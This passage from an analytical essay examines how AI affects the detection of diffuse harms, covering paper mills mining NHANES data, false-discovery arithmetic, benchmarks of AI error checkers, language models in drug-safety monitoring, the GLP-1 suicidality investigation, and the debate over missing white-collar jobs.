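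This also suits people who want to publish as many papers as possible. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 NHANES papers from the past decade, in 147 journals, that linked a single factor, such as vitamin D, with a single condition, such as depression. There were an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

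Suchak and colleagues suspect paper mills, which are covert businesses that sell low-quality or invented manuscripts, and think that AI helps them work faster. The evidence for AI's part is circumstantial. The number of papers in 2022 was already eight times the earlier average, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only on 30 November that year, so ready-made software and pressure to publish probably explain the start of the surge. Most of the growth came from papers with a primary author based in China, which made up 292 of the 316 papers from 2021 to 2024, compared with 2 of the 25 from 2014 to 2020.

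So many separate papers create a statistical problem. Researchers usually call a link significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that data at least as striking would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no link. Anyone who tests a hundred links that don't exist will therefore "find" about five. A team that tests many links at once is supposed to correct for this, but a paper about one link makes no such correction, even if dozens of other people are testing other links in the same data.

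Suchak and colleagues corrected the p-values in 28 papers that each linked something to depression, treating the papers as one batch and raising each p-value according to the size of the batch and the link's rank within it. The p-value for muscle mass, for example, rose from 0.008 to 0.059. Only 13 of the 28 links were still significant. Two of those involved pollutants, cadmium and PFAS (the chemical family that includes PFOA). The links with organophosphorus pesticides and with ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, were no longer significant.

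This evidence against the pesticides is weak, but that doesn't mean they are harmless. Nor do these results show that cadmium causes depression. NHANES measures exposure and illness at the same time, so its data can't show which came first. Depressed people may smoke more, and cigarette smoke contains cadmium. The papers typically adjusted for smoking, but such adjustments are seldom complete. The correction may also have been too lenient, because it counted only published links, and nobody knows how many others people tested and dropped.

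Many authors also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, 4 used every available year. Two of the others linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. There may be innocent reasons for such choices, but an author who is free to choose the years can pick those that give the result they want.

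Several research groups often report the same link between an exposure and an outcome. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that covered the same pairing as at least one other. The number of such papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three pairings had six papers each. Six papers that agree are not six independent confirmations, because they all draw on the same survey, but a reader might count them that way.

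### Beyond one survey

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined how far the problem had spread by counting the papers that mentioned any of 36 health datasets in their titles or abstracts. They fitted a standard forecasting model to the counts for 2014 to 2022 and projected it to 2025. Nine datasets, including NHANES, UK Biobank and the US regulator's database of suspected drug side effects, had more papers than the upper end of the forecast range. Together the nine had 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast.

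The titles had also become more alike. Among papers using one American mortality database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025. The number of genomics papers, used as a comparison, grew only 1.4-fold over the same period, and the wording of their titles hardly changed. Most of the growth came from China, but papers using TriNetX, a commercial network of patient records, multiplied mainly in the United States, where many were intended for conferences.

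Spick and colleagues counted papers without reading them, so their result does not mean that 11,577 papers are wrong. Some of the growth has good causes, such as UK Biobank's release of new data. Nine years is also a short record for forecasting the next three. The method can't distinguish a paper mill from thousands of individuals who each use a chatbot. That matters for the remedy, because a court order closing a paper mill would not stop those individuals.

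The flood of papers reaches regulators and doctors through systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and weigh them together. *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026), a post from the GRADE Working Group, which develops methods for grading medical evidence, advises reviewers to treat formulaic titles, implausibly large effects and missing corrections as warning signs. Journals receive the papers earlier, and Byrne and Stender (2025) report in *More science friction for less science fiction* that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals' processes.

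Some publishers now discourage all papers based on open health data. Spick and colleagues would rather have data owners approve each project and researchers register their analyses in advance. They also suggest that journals stop publishing simple associations from open datasets, since anyone could now compute them on demand. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a milder approach and sets out what researchers who use such data should report. Refusing all papers based on open data would hurt honest outsiders most, because these data are the nearest equivalent a small research group has today to the union lists that Selikoff used in his asbestos research.

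### More papers, and fewer clues to their quality

The number of papers is growing outside health too. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They came from three archives covering physics, mathematics, computing, biology and the social sciences. To detect AI use, the researchers compared the wording of each abstract with abstracts from before ChatGPT and with versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. Authors' output rose by 36 to 60 per cent, depending on the archive, after their first abstract with signs of AI use, compared with similar authors whose abstracts showed no such signs.

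The number of papers rose most among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, by between 43 and 89 per cent, presumably because writing in English had taken them more time. Some of the extra papers may therefore be sound research that would previously have gone unwritten or unread. Translation alone might have brought Müller's 1939 study of smokers more readers.

AI has also made elaborate prose, which reviewers used as a rough sign of careful work, less reliable as a guide. Among preprints without signs of AI, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to end up in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted preprints, they were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on the author's reputation and institution instead. That would be bad for research on slow harms, where outsiders such as Patterson have been important.

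Scientists with several papers to write up have more reason to start using AI, so the study does not prove that AI caused the extra output. The detector also misses text that authors have edited heavily. The models of that period were far weaker than today's.

By September 2026, arXiv, the largest of the three archives, was receiving 40,363 papers a month, up from 20,569 two years earlier. Boboris (2026) writes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that these submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for support from staff and moderators. On 1 October arXiv limited every author to two new submissions a month and described the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. It had already tightened its policy on careless use of AI. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper, such as fabricated citations, risk a year's suspension.

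Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record to the time of volunteer moderators, when researchers with AI can now get from a question to a result in days. The complaint is fair, because the cap treats a productive group and a paper mill alike. But moderators' time was already the limit before the cap, and without a cap, a careful paper waits in the same queue as the others. arXiv carries little research on toxic chemicals, so the cap matters here mainly as evidence that people can't check papers as fast as AI helps to write them.

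### How many of the findings are true?

A simple calculation shows what happens when testing becomes easy. Suppose scientists test 1,000 possible links between exposures and illnesses, of which 50 are real. Their studies detect 80 per cent of real links (their statistical power), so they find 40. At a significance threshold of 5 per cent, they also get about 48 false positives from the 950 links that are not real. About 46 per cent of their positive findings are therefore true.

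Now suppose automation lets the researchers test 10,000 links. They had already tried many of the plausible ones, so the larger set contains only 100 real links. They find 80 of these, along with 495 false ones, so only 14 per cent of their positive findings are true.

If *p* is the proportion of tested links that are real, the proportion of positive findings that are true is

0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

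The number of tests does not appear in the formula, so the figure would have stayed at 46 per cent if 500 of the 10,000 links had been real. Reliability falls in the example because easier testing encourages people to try less plausible ideas, which cuts *p* from 5 to 1 per cent.

| Scenario | Real links tested | True findings | False findings | Proportion true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 links, 5% threshold | 50 | 40 | 48 | 46% |
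| 10,000 links, 5% threshold | 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10,000 links, with a checker | 100 | 72 | 99 | 42% |
| 10,000 links, 0.1% threshold | 100 | 31 | 10 | 76% |

Mass testing also doubles the number of real harms found, from 40 to 80. Whether that helps depends on how the findings are investigated. An agency that could investigate 50 findings a year, picked at random, would come across about 23 real harms in the smaller set of findings and about 7 in the larger one.

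A checker that removed 80 per cent of the false findings and 10 per cent of the true ones would bring the proportion of true findings back up to 42 per cent, but it would also discard 8 real harms. If the same studies used a threshold of 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, three quarters of the findings would be true, but the scientists would miss 69 of the 100 real harms. Geneticists also had many unreliable findings, and they combined much stricter thresholds with much larger samples, which preserve the power to detect small effects. Someone studying the neighbours of a single factory can't enlarge the sample in this way, because the number of neighbours is limited.

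These numbers are invented and include only errors due to chance. Real studies also contain errors from confounding, in which a third factor, such as poverty, raises both the exposure and the risk of illness. A confounded link can pass any threshold if the sample is big enough, so the true proportions would probably be lower.

### How good are AI checkers?

Some AI checkers already find a useful number of real mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,500 published papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. They told it to look only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers examined 316 of these flags and agreed with 263, or 83 per cent. In one paper, the checker found that the authors had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold.

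To find out what the checker missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60 per cent of them. Most of the mistakes it finds in published work are minor. The human reviewers thought that only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes might affect a result or mislead a reader, even though the checker had flagged something potentially serious in every one of the papers.

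*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, using 713 planted errors that each invalidated one of a paper's main claims. GPT-5 did best of five leading models, identifying the right passage 39 per cent of the time with ten guesses and 19 per cent with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 20 per cent with ten guesses.

Models miss more errors when nobody tells them to look for them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) reports on two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, that reviewed papers submitted to an AI conference. They caught 12 per cent of 145 planted errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22 per cent when told to cross-check the paper. They also gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, including the clearly rejected papers, to which people had given an average of 3.4. Half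 of the reviews written without access to the figures still described figures.

Other models report errors far too often. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors of method. DeepSeek R1 70B and GPT-OSS 120B reported errors in between 58 and 95 per cent of the articles they gave a verdict on, depending on the journal, and Gemma 3 27B did so for at least 97 per cent in every journal. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found that some of the reported errors were wrong, some were right but trivial, and two were plausible.

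A checker like that does not make the findings more reliable. If it rejected 95 per cent of both the true and the false findings in the example of 10,000 links, 4 true and 25 false ones would remain, so the proportion of true findings would still be 14 per cent. The same three models also failed to identify more than 80 per cent of 161 prominent retracted articles as retracted. They had no web access, and a web search would usually have found the retraction.

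GPT-5 and the other models in these tests came out in 2025 or earlier, so the results probably understate what the best checkers can do now. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Several of its answers seemed wrong at first but turned out to expose errors in the human solutions. A model that can do this could also catch many of the wrong formulas in published papers.

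Better models will not remove every false finding, however, because some false findings come from papers with no visible error. If twenty groups each test a different harmless chemical and one gets a significant result by chance, that group may write a flawless paper. The evidence that its result was a fluke is in the other nineteen studies, which nobody published. So a checker that finds 60 per cent of planted mistakes would not necessarily remove 60 per cent of false links between exposures and illnesses.

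AI could do more if it reanalysed the data instead of only reading the paper. For an NHANES study, it could rerun the analysis on every available survey year, try other reasonable adjustments, and report how often the link still appears. This works only if the checker can get the data, so restrictions on access that block paper mills could also hinder the people trying to catch them.

### Who does the criticism serve?

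A tool that can find something wrong with almost any paper is a nuisance to an editor, but it could help a company that wants to prolong doubt about a harm, as the tobacco companies did. AI can produce a detailed critique of a study in minutes, while the scientists who wrote the study may need days to answer it.

The chemical industry has already paid for such a tool. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association of US chemical makers, funds a research programme that has supported the risk analyst Tony Cox's work since 2023. Cox's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a “Causal Research Assistant”* describes an assistant that uses language models to examine papers on the health effects of exposures, assess whether the evidence supports their causal claims, and suggest improvements. A trial with authors and reviewers at the journal *Global Epidemiology* ended early because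 too few people took part.

*An AI assistant for critically assessing and synthesizing clusters of journal articles* (Cox, 2025) presents a second, experimental version of the system, which reviews a group of papers on the claimed effects of a chemical, both individually and together. In the project summary, Cox aims to automate this analysis as far as possible, "ideally, entirely", and lists regulatory decisions among the intended uses. An extension from April 2025 was to compare epidemiological papers with a standard checklist for reporting such studies.

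The stated purpose is good. Cox (2024), in *An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning*, notes that authors and reviewers often struggle to draw sound causal conclusions from observational data, and the NHANES papers support this. Industry funding does not make a criticism wrong, but a set of criticisms can mislead even if each one is correct.

A company can use an AI tool that finds flaws in studies to criticise research selectively. Suppose that 60 of 100 studies find that a chemical does harm and 40 do not, and that all of them have flaws. If the company runs the tool only on the 60 and persuades a regulator to disregard half of them, the studies that find harm fall from 60 out of 100 to 30 out of 70. Every objection may be sound, but the company did not check the other 40 studies for flaws in the same way.

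Listing a study's flaws without asking which way they push the result is also misleading. An AI reviewer could have criticized Doll and Hill's 1950 study of smoking and lung cancer for relying on patients' memories and including only 29 non-smokers among its men, but those flaws didn't show that smoking was safe. Cornfield handled Fisher's objection better by calculating how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the link. Some flaws even hide a harm. When researchers estimate people's exposure with random error, as the C8 Science Panel had to do for PFOA, the error usually makes the link with disease look weaker than it is. A critic who reports only that the exposure data were imprecise gives the impression that the link is overstated.

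Automation could produce reassuring studies too. Suppose a study using all of a survey's participants would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real harm. A study using only a quarter of them would have about a 29 per cent chance, and would otherwise report no significant link. A company could run many of these smaller analyses and publish only those that found no link. Suchak and colleagues do not accuse anyone of doing this, but it would be hard to spot because researchers habitually use only a few survey years without explaining why.

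Scientists who suspect a harm can use the same methods. A good AI reviewer might have objected at once to Kehoe's first comparison group, because its members worked in the same plant as the men handling lead. Researchers have used a language model to trace industry ties in studies of benzene, cobalt and aspartame. Regulators could limit selective criticism by running the same AI reviewer, with the same instructions, on every study they consider, including those that manufacturers submit. They could also have it estimate how much each flaw might shift the result, and in which direction.

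## Can AI help regulators and epidemiologists notice a diffuse harm sooner?

AI can help people notice some diffuse harms sooner, mainly by turning written records into countable data. It is much less helpful for finding the cause, and it can't recover what nobody wrote down. The best evidence comes from medicines, because drug regulators have collected reports of suspected side effects for decades and researchers have now tested language models on those reports.

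### Why a small rise in risk is hard to see

Suppose 1 per cent of people normally develop some illness, and a chemical raises this to 1.1 per cent. If 100 million people are exposed, the chemical causes 100,000 extra cases. But a doctor with 1,000 exposed patients would see about 11 cases instead of 10, a difference too small to notice.

A researcher who wants to detect the rise has to compare exposed and unexposed groups that are big enough for the difference to stand out from chance. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

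*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent threshold, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,300 people per group. A rise from 1 to 1.1 per cent takes about 163,000, because the difference is ten times smaller and the formula squares it. Even then, the researcher is looking for roughly 1,790 cases in one group against 1,630 in the other.

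A hospital network that saw 20,000 newly exposed patients a year would need eight years to build up one such group. Ten networks of that size could do it in under a year by pooling their records. This is the main reason to hope that AI could bring warnings sooner, since much of what hospitals record is free text that nobody can afford to read and code by hand.

Bigger samples don't remove confounding, though. Suppose the chemical is harmless, but 0.8 per cent of non-smokers and 1.8 per cent of smokers get the illness. If 20 per cent of the unexposed group and 30 per cent of the exposed group smoke, the risk will be 1 per cent in the unexposed group and 1.1 per cent in the exposed group. A language model could extract smoking habits from doctors' notes so that researchers could adjust for them, but only if the doctors had asked patients about smoking.

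### How drug regulators look for warnings

Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports of suspected reactions. These reports don't show how many people took the drug or how many reactions went unreported, so analysts can't calculate the risk of a reaction from them. Instead, they check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug.

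The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 reports on one drug mention a certain reaction, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports on all other drugs.

| | Mention the reaction | Do not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on this drug | 40 | 960 |
| Reports on other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 |

The ratio is (40/960) divided by (1,000/99,000), or about 4.1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.0 to 5.7. Analysts commonly call a result a signal if the lower end of that interval is above 1.

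A ratio of 4.1 doesn't mean that the drug quadruples anyone's risk of the reaction. If the drug also caused nausea and people filed another 1,000 reports about it, the ratio would fall to 2.0, although the risk of the first reaction had not changed. News coverage can raise the ratio by prompting people to report a particular reaction.

Reports of suspected side effects work best for rare and striking injuries, such as the limb defects thalidomide caused around 1960. They work badly when a drug makes a common illness more common, because a doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller when a 65-year-old patient has a heart attack. Merck sold Vioxx for five years before a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

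### The alarm over GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), treat diabetes and obesity by imitating a gut hormone that reduces appetite. In 2023 Iceland's medicines agency received reports of suicidal thoughts and self-harm in people taking semaglutide or a related drug, liraglutide. That July, the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began investigating.

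Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024), in *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, searched a worldwide database of 36 million reports of suspected drug side effects. Of the 30,527 reports on semaglutide, 94 mentioned suicidal thoughts. About 65 would be expected at the rate for the whole database, so the signal came from about 29 extra reports. More than 20 million people a year were taking semaglutide or liraglutide at the time. The ratio of actual to expected reports also depended heavily on what the researchers compared semaglutide with.

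| Reports on semaglutide | Compared with | Reporting odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | All other drugs | 1.45 |
| Suicidal thoughts, leaving out reports that also listed antidepressants | All other drugs | 1.28 |
| Suicidal thoughts | Metformin, a diabetes drug | 3.86 |
| Suicidal thoughts | Orlistat, a weight-loss drug | 4.24 |
| Suicidal thoughts | Dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug | 5.56 |
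| Completed suicide | All other drugs | 0.10 |

Other analysts found an equally wide spread. *Postmarket safety profile of suicide/self-injury for GLP-1 receptor agonist* gives a ratio of 0.16 for suicide and self-injury across the class of drugs. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* gives a ratio of 3.98 for liraglutide compared with dulaglutide, another drug in the class. An analyst could find support for either conclusion without making an arithmetical mistake.

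Better evidence came from comparing patients on GLP-1 drugs with patients not taking them. The FDA (2026) first looked at individual trials, but they contained too few cases to give a clear answer. It then pooled 91 trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour on GLP-1 drugs compared with a placebo. It also used insurance claims to follow 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT-2 inhibitor, a different class of drug. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports 1.13 cases of self-harm per 1,000 patient-years on GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on SGLT-2 inhibitors. The hazard ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.08. An increase of more than 8 per cent, or about one extra case for every 10,000 patients treated for a year, is therefore unlikely.

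This is strong evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't settle the question for everyone. Trials usually exclude people who are already suicidal, and the comparison based on insurance claims covered acts of self-harm in people with diabetes, not suicidal thoughts in people taking the drugs to lose weight.

In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the labels of three GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. The warning had been there since approval because of experience with older medicines. The agency had taken two and a half years to resolve an alarm that began with a small number of reports. Some patients presumably avoided or stopped a useful drug in that time, though it is hard to say how many. The investigation was still worth doing, since nobody could have known the answer beforehand. But if AI produces ten times as many alarms, regulators will need far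 more trials, patient records and expert time to resolve them, just as scientists need more resources to deal with the growing number of automated papers.

### Turning notes and complaints into data

*Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (2026) reviews 49 studies published since 2015, 33 of which concern drugs already on sale. In a typical system, a model reads doctors' notes, patient forums or incident reports and picks out the names of drugs and symptoms. It then identifies whether the text links a symptom to a drug, and converts different wordings, such as "threw up" and "vomiting", into one standard term. Analysts can then apply ordinary statistical methods to the extracted data.

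Language models pick out drug reactions well in test material. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* covers 26 studies of clinical notes and describes a method using GPT-4 that had an F1 score of 0.921. F1 combines the share of real mentions that the model finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But few teams have checked their systems on records from elsewhere, and a model tuned to one hospital's abbreviations may do worse at another.

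Small errors matter when the illness is rare. A program that finds 92 per cent of real cases but also flags 0.5 per cent of healthy people would turn true rates of 1 and 1.1 per cent into recorded rates of about 1.4 and 1.5 per cent, and a study would need about 270,000 people per group instead of 163,000. The larger study is worthwhile if the program can read a million notes at low cost. Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous. If exposed people use hospitals where doctors write longer notes, the program may flag more of them by mistake, and the researchers will find a harm that doesn't exist.

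In the GLP-1 investigation, the FDA's study of insurance claims measured self-harm because claims record treatment for an injury but seldom what a patient was thinking. A model that read psychiatrists' and family doctors' notes could look for suicidal thoughts directly, including in people without diabetes. It would still miss anyone whose doctor never asked about them. Some of those patients post on forums, but people who post about a drug are not typical of those who take it.

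### Counting cases is better than judging them

Regulators also want to know whether a drug caused the reaction in a particular report. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, gave ChatGPT and Gemini models 50 American reports that each listed between 2 and 11 drugs, and asked them to pick the most likely cause. The models' choices matched those of an expert panel in 87 to 92 per cent of the 45 usable cases, about as often as pharmacy students' choices did (87 per cent). The suspect named in the original report matched the experts' view in only 78 per cent of cases. The experts accepted more than one drug in 28 of the usable cases, which made the task easier.

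The other five reports were unusable because, according to the recorded dates, the patient had started every drug after the reaction. Every start date was the first of a month, so whoever filled in the forms probably didn't know the real day, and no model can recover it.

*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, by Ha, Kim and colleagues at the same university in Seoul, describes a related test that apparently used most of the same reports. Four models graded 337 pairs of drugs and reactions on how likely it was that the drug caused the reaction, using a scale that runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the experts 80 per cent of the time, but a program that always answered "unlikely" would have scored 61 per cent. Of the pairs the experts graded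 "possible", Gemini got only 28 per cent right, calling 41 per cent "unlikely" and 32 per cent "probable". Experts often disagree about this category too.

Ha and colleagues suggest that regulators use models to do the first sorting of reports, with experts reviewing the "possible" cases. That makes sense for a severe allergic reaction an hour after an injection, but it could be a serious mistake for a diffuse harm. When a drug raises a risk from 1 to 1.1 per cent, it causes only one in eleven of the cases among its users. Even a perfect model, judging the cases one by one, would have to rate each as unlikely to be caused by the drug. The increase shows up only in the total number of cases, so a regulator that set the unlikely ones aside would discard all the evidence of the harm.

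### Would the warning come earlier?

To test whether a method detects side effects early, researchers need to know when regulators first accepted each one, and most reference collections leave that out. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026) supply the dates for 1,479 medicines approved across the European Union in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*. They collected every archived version of the official product information since 1995, used the model DeepSeek V3 to extract the listed side effects, and recorded when each one first appeared. Two researchers compared the latest versions with the originals and found the extraction 95.1 per cent accurate. Most errors were side effects the model had missed.

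The result is a list of 110,823 pairs of a drug and a side effect. Regulators added 25.5 per cent of these after the drug went on sale. Anyone can now test a new detection method on only the reports that predate each addition, and see whether it would have detected the side effect first. Without that cut-off, the method would get credit for finding reactions that doctors were reporting because they had read about them on the label.

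The dataset is limited as a test because it contains only side effects that regulators listed. It can't show how many false alarms a method would raise, or whether a method would find harms that regulators still haven't noticed, which would be its most valuable use for slow harms. A listing also doesn't prove causation, as the American suicide warning on GLP-1 drugs showed.

In the United States, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System on 11 March 2026. It replaces seven databases that together handled about 6 million reports a year. The FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter. Because the system covers medicines, vaccines, medical devices, food, cosmetics and tobacco products, a researcher who suspects an ingredient can more easily check whether it causes problems in both creams and food supplements. The FDA says the system includes AI tools that digitise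 reports and remove personal details. It also plans to receive whistleblowers' submissions through the system.

Real-time publication gives outside researchers a warning about three months sooner at most, which is useful but small compared with the years a diffuse harm can stay hidden. The launch did not change what companies have to report, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). If a doctor never suspects the drug, there is still no report. Anyone can now recalculate reporting odds ratios every day, and some people will publish alarming ones before anybody has compared patients.

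### When the regulator's own AI gets it wrong

Regulators also use AI internally. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a language model, for tasks such as summarising side-effect reports. The next month, CNN reported that current and former employees had seen it cite studies that did not exist and misrepresent real ones. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, as other language models can, and the agency said using it was voluntary.

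An error of this kind had already reached the public in May 2025, when a presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in American children. The report discussed diet, chemicals and other possible slow harms. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written the paper listed under her name. The *Washington Post* then found signs of OpenAI's software in the web addresses of some references. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the citations.

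Reporters could catch those citations because anyone can look up a reference. A wrong summary of 2,000 side-effect reports would be much harder to catch, since someone would have to read them all. Fabricated citations also do lasting damage to the case for acting on a real harm, because a manufacturer can keep pointing to them.

Errors will be harder to catch with fewer experts on staff. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them officially "high-impact", while the government was cutting its expert staff. Caputo is still hopeful that AI can help regulation, which is currently slow. Officials took three years to change one number, the US limit on fine particles in the air, which are a typical diffuse harm, and they had to process 700,000 public comments. AI could sort such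 comments and help courts and the public find the assumptions behind a decision. Caputo would require each agency to keep a file on the purpose, tests and updates of every AI system it uses in a decision, and would have judges defer to agencies that audit their systems properly. Such an audit could show how often a tool like Elsa invents studies, but somebody would still have to check the summary used in each decision.

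### When everyone is exposed at once

So far, researchers have always had an unexposed group to compare with. The FDA could answer the question about GLP-1 drugs because millions of people with diabetes took a different drug. If a whole country takes up a technology within a few years, researchers face Rose's problem of a universal exposure, with no unexposed group left.

The dispute over missing office jobs in the United States shows how hard it is to notice a diffuse harm. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the effect of AI may be showing up as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Such a harm is very diffuse, because people who never get an offer can't tell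 which job they would have had or why it disappeared.

*Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the economist Gad Levanon, has no comparison group, so it compares employment in a group of mainly white-collar American industries with what it would have been if they had kept growing at their 2015 to 2019 rate of 1.9 per cent a year. Employment was about 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent, below that trend. But if those industries would otherwise have grown by 1.4 per cent a year since 2019, the same figures imply a gap of only about 1.7 million, and nobody can observe which growth rate is right.

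Even measuring the gap accurately wouldn't show what caused it. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes a bank economist who thinks that the country needs fewer new jobs to stay at full employment because the workforce is ageing and immigration is lower. That view fits the low unemployment rate, 4.0 per cent in November, but is less able to explain why white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic could explain some of that difference, and they came at about the same time as ChatGPT's release.

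One way round the problem is to compare people who are more exposed with people who are less exposed. Edlich and Slok (2026) did this for 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They measured exposure by how much people used Anthropic's Claude for each occupation's tasks. They found that after 2023 real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the high-exposure occupations relative to the low-exposure ones, and they detected no effect on employment.

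That counts against the idea that AI had already removed many jobs, but only up to 2025, when the data end. The method also assumes that AI leaves the low-exposure occupations alone. If graduates who can't find office work take jobs in shops, AI affects both groups and the comparison understates its effect. The wage result is puzzling because the fall was largest among low-paid service workers. Their pay had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some of the decline may be a return to normal.

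Employers give a different answer. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 14 per cent of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said AI had reduced their workforce, while two thirds reported little or no change. A year earlier, 32 per cent had expected a reduction. Managers know which posts they cut on purpose, but they may not know why a department stopped asking for new staff. The combined evidence is compatible with AI having caused a good part of the gap or very little of it.

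Preserving a comparison group is easier than reconstructing one later. A government that plans to introduce an AI tutor in all its schools could do so over three years and draw lots to decide which schools go first. The schools still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Companies often release products in stages anyway, so they would only need to randomise the order and let outsiders study the results, though such access is hard to get.

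A staggered rollout needs many people, especially if each school joins as a whole. Pupils at the same school resemble each other, so each extra pupil adds less information than an unrelated person would. To compensate, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of pupils per school and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With 500 pupils per school and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 6, and detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 per cent would take nearly a million pupils in each group. A three-year rollout would also miss harms that take longer than three years to appear, as mesothelioma does.

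In a baseline survey, researchers measure the things a technology might damage, such as reading skills, sleep or the hiring of graduates, before most people use it, then repeat the same measurements for years. This gives them a measured starting point instead of an assumed one, though it can't rule out other causes that arise at the same time. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* describes gaps in the official American figures on work created by new technologies, so existing surveys may not be enough. Surveys would be more useful if they also recorded how much each person uses AI, because a harm that grows with use is harder to attribute to other causes, such as interest rates.

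Researchers can still collect a baseline for AI at work, but they won't be able to for long. In one 2026 survey that Rike and Buchanan cite, 53 per cent of American employees used AI at least a few times a year. The other 47 per cent are an imperfect comparison group, because many do different kinds of work and some have employers or competitors who use AI even if they don't.

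## Does AI leave investigative reporting weaker or stronger?

Reporters sometimes find harms that don't appear in any survey or medical record, because workers and whistleblowers talk to them. AI has made one part of their job, searching large collections of documents, far cheaper. It also seems to be drawing readers away from the news sites whose income pays for the rest of that job. So far, the newsrooms that could already afford investigations have gained the most.

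### What a local newspaper prevents

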